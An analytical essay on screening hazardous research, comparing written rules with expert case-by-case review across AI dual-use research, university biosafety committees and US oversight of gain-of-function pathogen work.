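# Expert Judgment and Written Rules in Screening Risky AI Research

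## What gets screened and the two ways of deciding

Research screening means checking scientific projects for their potential to cause serious harm, and changing, delaying or stopping those that are too risky. University biosafety committees, government funders, journals, conferences and, more recently, AI companies all do it. Much of the work that concerns them is dual-use research, meaning research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also help someone cause harm. For example, a program that finds security flaws can be used to fix them or to exploit them.

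Institutions have two basic ways of deciding which projects need attention. In case-by-case review, experts judge each project on its merits, with no criteria that settle the answer in advance. Under written criteria, screeners must flag any project covered by a list, definition or threshold fixed in advance. Almost every working system uses some of both. Lawyers have long argued about how much of each to use, and biologists have had their own version of the argument for two decades.

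### What makes AI research hazardous

Almost anything useful can be misused, so the possibility of misuse alone is not enough reason to screen research. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though no one blames the manufacturer. They suggest reserving the label "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. AI research can meet that standard in several ways.

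Sometimes the hazard is a capability of the system itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to write, reason and operate software). According to the model's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. That ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict them to security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

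A method can be hazardous even when all its parts are already commercially available. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that AI agents can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts from their posts. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and asked an agent to identify each person. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and mostly abstained on the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers point out that these users were easier targets than most, since someone who links a real name may not care much about anonymity. Agents let someone with a modest budget do to thousands of people what a skilled investigator could always have done to one.

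Other findings expose a weakness in somebody's defences. Companies that make DNA to order check incoming orders for dangerous sequences. In the essay *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, writes that researchers found AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of toxins such as ricin that these checks failed to catch. The team worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months on tests and patches for the checks. It published the findings in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

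Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort such dangers by what the research gives a wrongdoer. A product hazard is software that even people with little skill can use for harm as it stands. A data hazard is detailed information, such as model files or training data, that someone with some technical ability could use for harm. An attention hazard is only the idea that something is possible and worth trying. Reducing one hazard can make another worse. Silence about the protein result would have kept the idea from attackers, but the DNA companies could not fix a flaw they didn't know about, so Microsoft told the defenders first.

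### Where screening happens and what a screener can do

Someone could stop or change a project at several points. A funder can look at the proposal. A university or company can review the plan before work starts, the way ethics boards review experiments on people. A journal, conference or employer can review the manuscript, and whoever holds the code or the trained model can decide whether to release it. Anthropic has added another point, before its own staff get wide use of a new model. It held back an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review of its behaviour.

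Screening at the early points can save the most, but the screener has the least information then. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that assessing risk at the outset might threaten scientific openness less than withholding results does. They also concede that this is difficult because much AI research builds general abilities with many possible uses. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview's strength in security as a direct result of its general skill with software, so a reviewer who read the original plan might have found little to object to except the aim of building a better model.

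At release the evidence is much better, but mistakes are close to permanent. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" because a technology that has spread generally can't be taken back. Review before publication falls in between, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was early in proposing it for technical areas of special concern.

A screener who finds a problem can respond in several ways. The mildest is to give advice, which the researchers are free to ignore. A screener with more authority can require changes to the experiment or the text, delay the work until some defence is ready, restrict access to vetted people, or refuse outright. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide decisions about release into what to release (from a bare description of the idea to a working system), when (immediately, on a set date, after some outside event, or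 in increasingly powerful versions) and to whom.

The protein paper went through several of these outcomes in turn. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, as MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2025) reported. The journal later accepted an arrangement in which anyone who wants the more sensitive data or code must apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. The nonprofit's committee of biosecurity experts checks who the applicants are and what they intend. To prevent misuse, Lermen and colleagues published a general account of the attack and withheld the agent, the exact prompts and the configuration.

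Without an outside screener, researchers decide for themselves what to release, and their decisions vary. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 27 of them the researchers released source code or prompts, and in the other 27 they withheld both. Researchers who acknowledged dual use were no more likely to withhold this material, and 19 of their 31 papers included code or prompts. The comparison is rough because the tools surely differ in how much damage they could do, but it is hard to find a common policy in these decisions.

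### Rules and standards

Lawyers describe the difference between written criteria and case-by-case review as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer beforehand, while a standard leaves it to the decider. "Do not drive faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard. In AI, a rule might cover every model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while a standard would cover every model that poses an unreasonable risk. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is mostly about cost (rules cost more to write, standards cost more to apply), but it distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while whoever judges the act gives a standard its content afterwards.

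The timing matters to researchers because a scientist can work out alone whether a project counts under a clear rule, but under a standard has to ask the committee or guess what it will think. That certainty comes with predictable errors. A rule is overinclusive when it covers harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. A rule about computing power will probably be both, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are harmful. In principle, a standard avoids these errors because the decider can consider everything relevant. But the decider can still make mistakes, and nobody can identify those in advance by reading the standard.

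Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat the two as ends of a spectrum in *From Principles to Rules*. A requirement that the most advanced AI systems "should be safe and secure" is near the open-ended side, and a requirement to test them for dangerous abilities under a named protocol is near the other. They would start AI regulation towards the open-ended side and add rules over time, because they assume that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new. If that assumption is wrong, they say, more rules at the start might be better.

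Most screening systems combine written rules with expert judgment, because someone still has to decide how the words apply. The most widely accepted definition of worrying dual-use research, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis take from a 2004 US National Research Council report, covers research that "could reasonably lead to" knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Two careful biologists can read "reasonably" differently, so applying the definition takes judgment even though it is worded like a rule.

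A US advisory board later added seven categories of research, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis try to adapt to language models. One category covers research that makes a germ or toxin resist treatment or escape detection. Their version covers digital systems that behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, a description that fits the majority of capable language models. They seem to accept this, since they want all powerful generative AI research to count as dual-use research of concern. But a criterion this broad doesn't separate riskier projects from the rest, so reviewers still have to do that themselves.

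Even when a rule sets a numerical threshold, people have to weigh evidence to decide whether it has been met. Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold concerning AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It held the model back anyway, and noted in a footnote that this decision did not come from the policy, whose detailed criteria did not require it.

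Other systems start with judgment and use written factors or forms to guide it. Google stated in 2019 that each of its reviews for potential abuse was "content specific", and listed the factors it weighs, such as the scale of benefit against harm and the options for mitigation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal process. For each item that researchers want to withhold, a committee would use its judgment to complete and sign a five-part template covering who could misuse the item and how, how likely and how large the harm is, what could reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when to review the item again.

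### Four tests of a screening system

Consistency is how often independent reviewers or committees reach the same decision on the same project. Without it, a project's approval depends on which committee reviews it. Consistency differs from accuracy, since a committee that approves every project is perfectly consistent even if it should have rejected some. Psychologists have long compared experts with simple formulas on both measures. Experts can disagree even when given the same facts. When Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to disclose from the protein study, some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint.

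Error rates measure how often a screen flags a harmless project (a false positive) or lets a hazardous one through (a false negative).

A screening process is captured when it is bent towards the interests of those who run it or are subject to it. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and the obvious worry is that a company reviewer will approve a profitable release without enough scrutiny. Whittlestone and Ovadya raise another worry, that laboratories might use the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. A captured process can therefore flag too much as well as too little, so withholding many papers is poor evidence that a laboratory is being prudent.

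Capacity is the ability to keep up as the amount of research grows. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone were already describing researchers who vetted requests for their models by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) notes that the volume of plausible machine-generated manuscripts is now straining human peer review. Criteria that a clerk or a program can apply should handle large volumes better than a committee can, at least until the flagged projects reach a human reviewer.

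### A worked example

Suppose a funder screens 10,000 projects, of which 20 are hazardous. The base rate, the share of screened projects that are hazardous, is 0.2%. Suppose also that the screen catches 90% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

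Of the 517 flags, 18 are right, or about 3.5%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of hazardous projects that the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, harmless projects can account for most of the flags because they far outnumber hazardous ones. Even if the screen caught all 20 hazards, only 3.9% of its flags would be correct. Instead, lowering the share of harmless projects it flags from 5% to 0.2% would make just under half of its flags correct. If one project in ten were hazardous, two-thirds of the original screen's flags would be correct.

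The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes nearly the same calculation for lie-detector tests on government employees. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, a test that caught 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even assuming a more accurate polygraph than was likely in the field. The Council found that the base rate mattered more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it. It warned against assuming that a test good enough for criminal suspects, many of whom are guilty, is good enough for screening a whole workforce. Similarly, a research committee that does well on the few projects worried colleagues bring to it may do badly when screening everything a university produces.

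Whether 499 false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. If a second reader spends an hour on each flagged project, the reviews take about 13 working weeks in total, which seems a small amount of time for a chance to stop 18 hazards. If a flag means refusal, the funder rejects 499 harmless projects. This is the case for a broad first screen and a careful second one. Second reviewers with the same error rates, judging independently, would keep the flags on about 16 of the 18 hazards and only 25 of the 499 harmless projects. Roughly 39% of the remaining flags would then be right, though about two more hazards would get through. Real second reviewers would probably bring a smaller gain, because they read the same documents and often trained in the same field, so their judgments would not be fully independent.

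A screener can also choose which kind of error to prefer. The National Research Council explains that moving a test's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that only a more accurate test reduces both. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, in June 2026, it set strict automatic filters on dangerous requests and accepted that they would also catch harmless ones. It could accept this because a less capable model still answered the flagged requests.

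### Why true error rates are rarely known

A real funder would see only 517 flags and 9,483 approvals, without the table above to show that two of the approvals were mistakes. Spot checks are a weak way to find mistakes this rare. An auditor with perfect judgment who re-examined 500 randomly chosen approvals would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the two missed hazards. For an even chance, the auditor would have to re-examine nearly 2,800.

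Waiting for harm to expose the mistake does not work well either. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, before a result leads to harm, a wrongdoer has to hear of the capability, turn it into something usable and then find it worth the continued effort. Any of these steps can take years or never happen. When they wrote, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years and nobody had yet made it into an easy-to-use product, so the lack of recorded harm was weak evidence that it was safe.

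When harm does come, it may have no single source. Two papers that look harmless can combine into something dangerous, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem. Or a field can advance in steps so small that no single paper crosses a line, which they call the "slow drip" problem. A screener may have approved every one of those papers without making an identifiable mistake. People who misuse research also have good reason to hide where they learned it. False positives are not much easier to confirm, because nobody finds out whether a stopped project would have hurt anyone.

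The National Research Council wrote that base rates are "never known for any type of screening situation" and settled for rough bounds. Researchers can get around this mainly by building the test cases themselves. Microsoft's team could see what the DNA checks missed because it had designed the altered sequences, though it had only computer predictions of which ones would be dangerous. Someone could test a committee in much the same way by secretly adding invented proposals to the ones it reviews. Without such tests, outsiders have to judge a screening system by what they can observe, mostly how often its reviewers agree, how many projects they flag, how long they take, and which of their failures became public.

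## University biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local committee that reviews an institution's work with engineered genetic material and other biological hazards. American universities have had them since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for the new technique of splicing DNA from one organism into another. In 1974, a panel of scientists chaired by Paul Berg, one of the technique's inventors, had warned of possible hazards. The next year, Berg chaired a meeting of mostly senior scientists at Asilomar, California, that outlined the safety system. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) compares an IBC to a local court.

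The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding, not a law. An institution that takes NIH funds for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids must apply the Guidelines to all such research, whoever pays for it, and may lose funding if it doesn't.

### Members and written categories

NIH requires a biosafety committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the work. At least two must come from outside the institution and represent the local community's interest in health and the environment. Institutions that do large-scale or high-containment work must also appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories, advises researchers and sits on the committee.

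The Guidelines sort disease agents into four risk groups by the harm they do to healthy adults. Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be preventable or treatable, and for Group 4 agents there is usually no prevention or treatment. A separate scale of biosafety levels, also from 1 to 4, describes how strictly the laboratory must contain the work. The group number is usually the starting point for choosing the level, so engineering a Group 3 virus would normally take place at level 3.

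A second set of written categories settles who has to review an experiment.

| Kind of experiment | Review |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could weaken control of a disease | NIH's director and the committee must approve, after public notice |
| Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | NIH's science policy office and the committee must approve |
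| Putting engineered genetic material into people | The committee must approve first |
| Most engineering of disease agents, much work with live animals, cultures of more than 10 litres | The committee must approve first |
| Anything not listed elsewhere, such as work using only harmless microbes | The researcher notifies the committee on starting, and it reviews the work afterwards |
| Exempt work, such as most work with DNA outside any cell or virus | None |

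A clerk could apply some of these rules. NIH defines the toxins by a numerical measure of potency, and anyone can tell whether a culture exceeds 10 litres. The entry on drug resistance is harder, because someone has to predict what the change could do to the control of a disease. A committee that is unsure can ask NIH to decide. NIH warns in the Guidelines that they will never be complete, since nobody can foresee every experiment. It tells institutions to follow the intent of the Guidelines as well as the specifics, and calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

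The committee reviews containment, facilities, procedures and staff training. These help prevent infections and escapes, but they have little to do with whether somebody could misuse the published results, which is the concern in most of the AI examples above.

### One protocol from registration to approval

NIH (2026) has drafted a template for committees' minutes, with sample entries. In one, a researcher uses a virus that can't reproduce to carry marker genes into the brain cells of mice. An ordinary project like this goes through roughly seven steps.

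1. The researcher works out which category applies. This step rests on the written categories, and a modified virus going into live animals will generally need the committee's approval first. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of the category to register the work anyway, which accepts some unnecessary reviews in order to miss fewer projects.
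2. The researcher fills in a registration document. This is also written down in advance. The form has to give the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the virus that will carry them, any foreign protein that will result and the proposed containment.
3. The researcher makes a first risk assessment. It begins with a written list, the risk groups, and continues with judgment about whether the changes to the virus make it more or less dangerous than its parent.
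4. Someone examines the protocol before the meeting, using judgment. At Harvard Medical School the biosafety officer carries out a risk assessment. Zach Adelman, a former chair of Virginia Tech's committee, told Undark that protocols there ran to 50 to 100 pages. He assigned each one to members with relevant expertise, or to somebody at another institution if Virginia Tech had nobody suitable.
5. The committee meets. Written rules on quorums and conflicts of interest determine who can take part, but the discussion of risks is a matter of judgment.
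6. The committee sets the biosafety level, starting from the written default and adjusting it by judgment. The template's sample decision requires level 2 while researchers inject the animals and for 72 hours afterwards, then level 1. Nobody could read that answer off the risk group alone.
7. Members vote, again using judgment. The sample motions are to approve, to approve on conditions, or to defer until the researcher supplies more information. Refusal is not among them.

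The written categories matter mostly at the start, when they determine how much review a project gets. Committee members can agree on a project's category and still disagree about the precautions it needs. At a meeting of New York Medical College's committee that Undark observed, members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which researchers often use to deliver genes, belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2.

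### How well the committees perform

For *Biotechnology* (1987), Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, surveyed the chairs of all 312 registered committees and received 261 replies. It concluded that the committees generally complied with the Guidelines, though not evenly. Of the private-sector committees, 73% had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% in the public sector. Registration was voluntary for companies, and only about half of those doing this research had registered a committee, so these were probably the more careful ones. Committees also lacked some of the expertise that their chairs wanted. Although 116 chairs thought it at least moderately important to have an ecologist among the institution's own members, only one committee had one.

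These chairs were reporting on their own committees, and people who asked for documents got a worse impression. In 2004 Edward Hammond, an activist who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 committees for their minutes. Many institutions refused, and some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State, which did research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. The Sunshine Project surveyed 439 committees and rated fewer than 5% as giving adequate public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

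Hammond was mostly measuring openness, and a committee that answers letters badly may still review projects well. But a committee that never meets can't review them at all. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a repost of a press article, reports that NIH officials and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, which they said were broadly written and open to several interpretations. This may clear the universities of bad faith, but it is also an admission that they were applying the same document differently.

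Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that answered were violating NIH requirements by failing to train their members, and many by approving research without input from the full committee. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. This can produce false negatives that no study of the committee's decisions would detect.

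NIH sometimes steps in. Around 2007 it found that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman recalled that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". But NIH does not audit committees to check that they function. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in its science policy office, told Undark that auditing "isn't really our role as a funder" and that NIH deals with problems as they arise.

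In March and April 2024, researchers sent 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts a survey, mainly about dual-use research and dangerous pathogens, and 541 replied in full or in part. At institutions with one biosafety professional, 20% of respondents said they reviewed projects for dual-use risks beyond what federal policy required. The figure was 66% for teams of four and 56% for teams of five or more. Larger teams also tended to work where there was more high-risk research, so the survey can't show what would happen if a small institution hired more people.

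In the same survey, 64 respondents from at least 49 institutions said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (roughly, germs altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease). Yet only three institutions had submitted such research for federal review. The researchers could not tell whether respondents read the definition more broadly than the government did, most of the work had no federal funding and so didn't need the review, or the government was missing most of it.

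Practitioners expect to read definitions differently from one another. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 where 45 invited biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a new federal policy on dual-use research. Participants complained of undefined terms, and one asked for clearer communication so that "Institution A" and "Institution B" would not interpret the same rules differently. The policy had not yet taken effect, so these experienced participants were predicting inconsistency rather than measuring it.

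Some variation is also reasonable. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national benchmarking survey, attributes the "vast differences" among committees to the size, scope and needs of their institutions. A hospital that tests gene therapies doesn't need the same kind of committee as a university that studies coronaviruses.

None of these studies gave the same protocol to several committees and compared the results, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the reviewers and how much from the projects. Public meeting minutes may now make a rough comparison easier. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, committees must post the minutes of all meetings held since June 2025 on a public website. Since many laboratories use similar disabled viruses, a researcher could compare the precautions that different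 committees require for nearly identical work.

The error rates are even less certain. GAO auditors wrote that the field's safety record was considered exemplary, but this did not necessarily reflect how well the committees had done their job. Many scientists thought the technique posed little risk, and much of the research was exempt from review.

### Colleagues reviewing colleagues

Under the Guidelines, members may not help review a project if they are taking part in it or have a direct financial interest in it. This rule doesn't cover the interest that all employees have in their institution's grants, or the awkwardness of criticising a colleague. Adelman was seeking tenure when he became chair, so he needed the approval of senior academics, but the job sometimes required him to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough.

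Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has served on the Rutgers University committee for 20 years, thinks his committee works well but the system has a "built-in conflict of interest", because each institution evaluates the research it will perform. He told Undark that an independent federal agency should enforce binding rules instead. A city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made a similar complaint about NIH in 1976, saying that an agency that funds and encourages research has a vested interest when it also regulates that research.

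Outside members are supposed to promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals. About 70% of the chairs in the GAO survey agreed that they did, and 76% would have kept them even if NIH had not required it. However, these members came most often from genetic engineering, the field under review. Decades later, Undark found that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Their expertise can still be useful. On Columbia University's committee, a community member with clinical research expertise questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures to keep the viruses from mingling.

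Some clinical research sites pay a company to provide their biosafety committee. This keeps members from having to review their colleagues' work, but the company has a commercial reason to keep its customers happy, and a site that finds it too strict can look for another. An outside company is also likely to know less about the laboratory. NIH requires the institution to post the committee's minutes on the institution's website, where local residents can read them.

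The best argument for local review is that the reviewers know the laboratory. Adelman's committee considered the researcher's experience, the laboratory space and the staff's training, much of which is hard to judge from a distance. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, argues that institutions also have their own interest in avoiding a weak committee, which can get them into trouble in many ways.

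But local people can supply this knowledge without having the final say. In Boston, research at biosafety levels 3 and 4 needs approval from both the university's own committee and an independent one convened by the city's public health commission. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the local regulations do not necessarily make anyone safer and that the delays can be frustrating. Some frustration is to be expected, since her university has to follow the regulations. The city council can also raise concerns about the highest-risk projects, but it had never done so. That could mean the extra check was unnecessary, or that the earlier reviews had already dealt with any problems.

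Local knowledge also helps more with some questions than with others. A colleague down the corridor may know that a laboratory is careless with needles, but has no particular advantage in judging whether a paper would help a terrorist.

### NIH's draft replacement for the Guidelines

In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes it as covering all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research". The current Guidelines cover work with a virus only if it involves engineered or synthetic genetic material, however dangerous the virus is in its natural form, though other federal rules may apply. The draft would drop engineered plants and add toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease. Some universities already cover such hazards. Under the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety*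 (2023), work with infectious agents and biological toxins also goes to the committee.

The relief for low-risk work would come mainly from delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves a project on the committee's behalf. NIH currently forbids this, but the draft would allow it for some classes of research, including work with natural Group 2 agents, engineered Group 1 agents and well-characterised cell lines (NIH, 2026). Committees would record the delegated approvals in their minutes. Delegated review is close to the shortcut that earlier surveys counted as a violation.

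This seems a sensible way to handle a larger workload, since it saves the full committee's time for the projects most likely to need it. It also relies more on the written classes. If a researcher describes a project wrongly and the single reviewer doesn't notice, the only remaining check may be the project's entry in a list of approvals.

The committees would also become easier to compare, because institutions would have to use standard templates for minutes and incident reports and publish every incident report, including minor ones that they don't send to NIH. Each institution would give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. Committees could lower the containment level for Group 2 agents on their own, but an initial request to do so for a Group 3 or 4 agent would still go to NIH.

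NIH has also asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly when researchers modify an agent. The current Guidelines already acknowledge that an organism built from the genes of several others may have no obvious parent whose risk group can be looked up.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the current Guidelines would remain in force until at least late April 2027.

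### What the committees see of AI research

University biosafety committees review very little risky AI research. Under the Guidelines, research starts when genetic material is introduced into an organism, cell or virus. A biologist can therefore use an AI model to design a new protein or virus without asking the committee, and needs its approval only to build the design. Microsoft's study of altered toxins would have needed no approval under these rules even if a university had done it, because it used only computer predictions. Training the AI model would not need approval either, although a model that other people can copy might be a greater hazard than any single experiment.

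When physical work does follow, the Guidelines direct reviewers to start by assuming that every sequence will function as it did in its original host. This assumption is cautious for a gene copied from nature but much less helpful for an AI-generated sequence, which has no original host. The Guidelines call for committee members with expertise in genetic engineering and, for some projects, in plants, animals or gene therapy, but they do not call for expertise in machine learning.

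The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, was mainly about laboratory research, but it included voluntary guidance on in silico research, which is done wholly by computer. It encouraged institutions to oversee projects, including AI projects, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a novel biological agent or toxin. Reviewers would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and consider how to share the results and data responsibly. This review is broader than an institutional biosafety committee's usual one because it includes misuse.

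Institutions that broke the policy's binding requirements could lose federal funding, but they were free to ignore its guidance on computer research. Gillum and colleagues recount that President Trump rescinded the policy, including that guidance, by executive order in 2025.

NIH's 2026 draft would not extend oversight to computer-only design of pathogens and toxins. It applies to biomedical research "in laboratory settings", and everything on its list of biohazards is physical. NIH asked commenters to point out any inadvertent gaps in oversight, and this is an obvious candidate unless NIH left it out on purpose.

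## US review of dangerous pathogen research, from expert board to written definition

Biosafety committees mainly judge whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. Since 2011 the US government has also been trying to decide which experiments on dangerous pathogens should happen at all, and how much of the results scientists should publish. This effort began with a board of experts arguing over two finished papers, and the government now has a written definition of research that no federal agency may fund. The arguments have mostly been about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Biologists do this routinely, but it becomes contested when the organism causes disease.

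### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding changed the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 sometimes infects people, often severely, but doesn't spread easily from one person to another, so a version that spread between mammals was alarming. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, cites two sources that describe the work as valuable because it identified mutations that could let the virus evolve in the wild to spread among people, but anyone who wanted to make such a virus could have used the same information.

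Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this. Flu researchers also voluntarily halted their work on the virus. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, writes that the halt ended in January 2013.

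The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the results more fully, and Fouchier's now made clear that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. Members had heard a confidential security briefing. They had also come to think that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Officials had also found no workable way to give the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers appeared within three months.

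Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. In a letter to NIH that April, he accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce the result the board reached. He thought they wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a serious weighing of risks and benefits.

The 12–6 vote is better evidence that expert boards are inconsistent than the reversal is. Eighteen experts read the same manuscript, heard the same speakers and still disagreed. In the reversal, the same people gave opposite answers about the same experiments within a few months, but they had better information the second time, and the freedom to change one's mind is one of the main attractions of case-by-case review.

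Osterholm's letter is harder to assess, because a member who loses a vote has an obvious reason to blame the meeting. Still, NIH had paid for both experiments and provided the board's staff, so there was reason to worry about its influence on the board even if everyone acted in good faith. The board also became involved very late, when the viruses already existed and it could affect only how widely the details spread.

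### A list of agents, then a looser test

On the day the March meeting opened, the government issued a policy meant to find such projects earlier. It required federal agencies to look for dual-use research of concern in the work they funded, using a three-part test. The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. It also had to be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Reviewers then had to judge whether someone could misapply the results to threaten public health or national security. A 2014 policy required research institutions to look for such research too.

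The list of agents made the first part of this test easy. It also kept the number of proposals and projects to review manageable, because reviewers could ignore any that didn't involve a listed agent. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 a year that did from December 2017 to June 2024.

The list was written in response to the bird-flu papers and would certainly have covered them, but it contained no coronaviruses. In October 2014 the government had to make a separate decision to pause funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses behind SARS and MERS. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Francis Collins, then NIH's director, explaining that his agency had funded such studies because they help scientists understand how a pathogen interacts with people and assess its pandemic potential.

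Adding an agent to a list can also have drawbacks. A separate federal programme regulates who may possess certain dangerous agents. When a new coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had to decide whether to add it to the programme's list. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), they told auditors that listing it would burden the clinics and laboratories diagnosing and treating patients. The law let the department waive the requirements for at most 60 days. In November 2021, the department listed only certain laboratory-made hybrids of the old and new SARS viruses, which clinics would not encounter in patients.

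The test that HHS adopted in 2017 for funding proposals did not list specific pathogens. Funding agencies had to refer a project for department-level review if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence (the severity of the disease it causes).

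The definition could cover a virus that nobody had thought to list, but it relied on vague terms, with four uses of "likely" and a "reasonably" in front of it. GAO found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could read it differently and HHS could not be sure that it was seeing every project it should. Outsiders could do little to check, because HHS disclosed so little about the review group's members that GAO could not tell whether the group had the necessary expertise, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO recommended a standard for the phrase and more openness about the group. Nearly three years later, in December 2025, HHS had done neither.

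The requirement of high virulence also excluded less lethal pathogens, and in 2022 the biosecurity board proposed reviewing work on those as well. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in The New York Times that COVID-19 kills a small share of the people who catch it but spreads so easily that it devastated the world.

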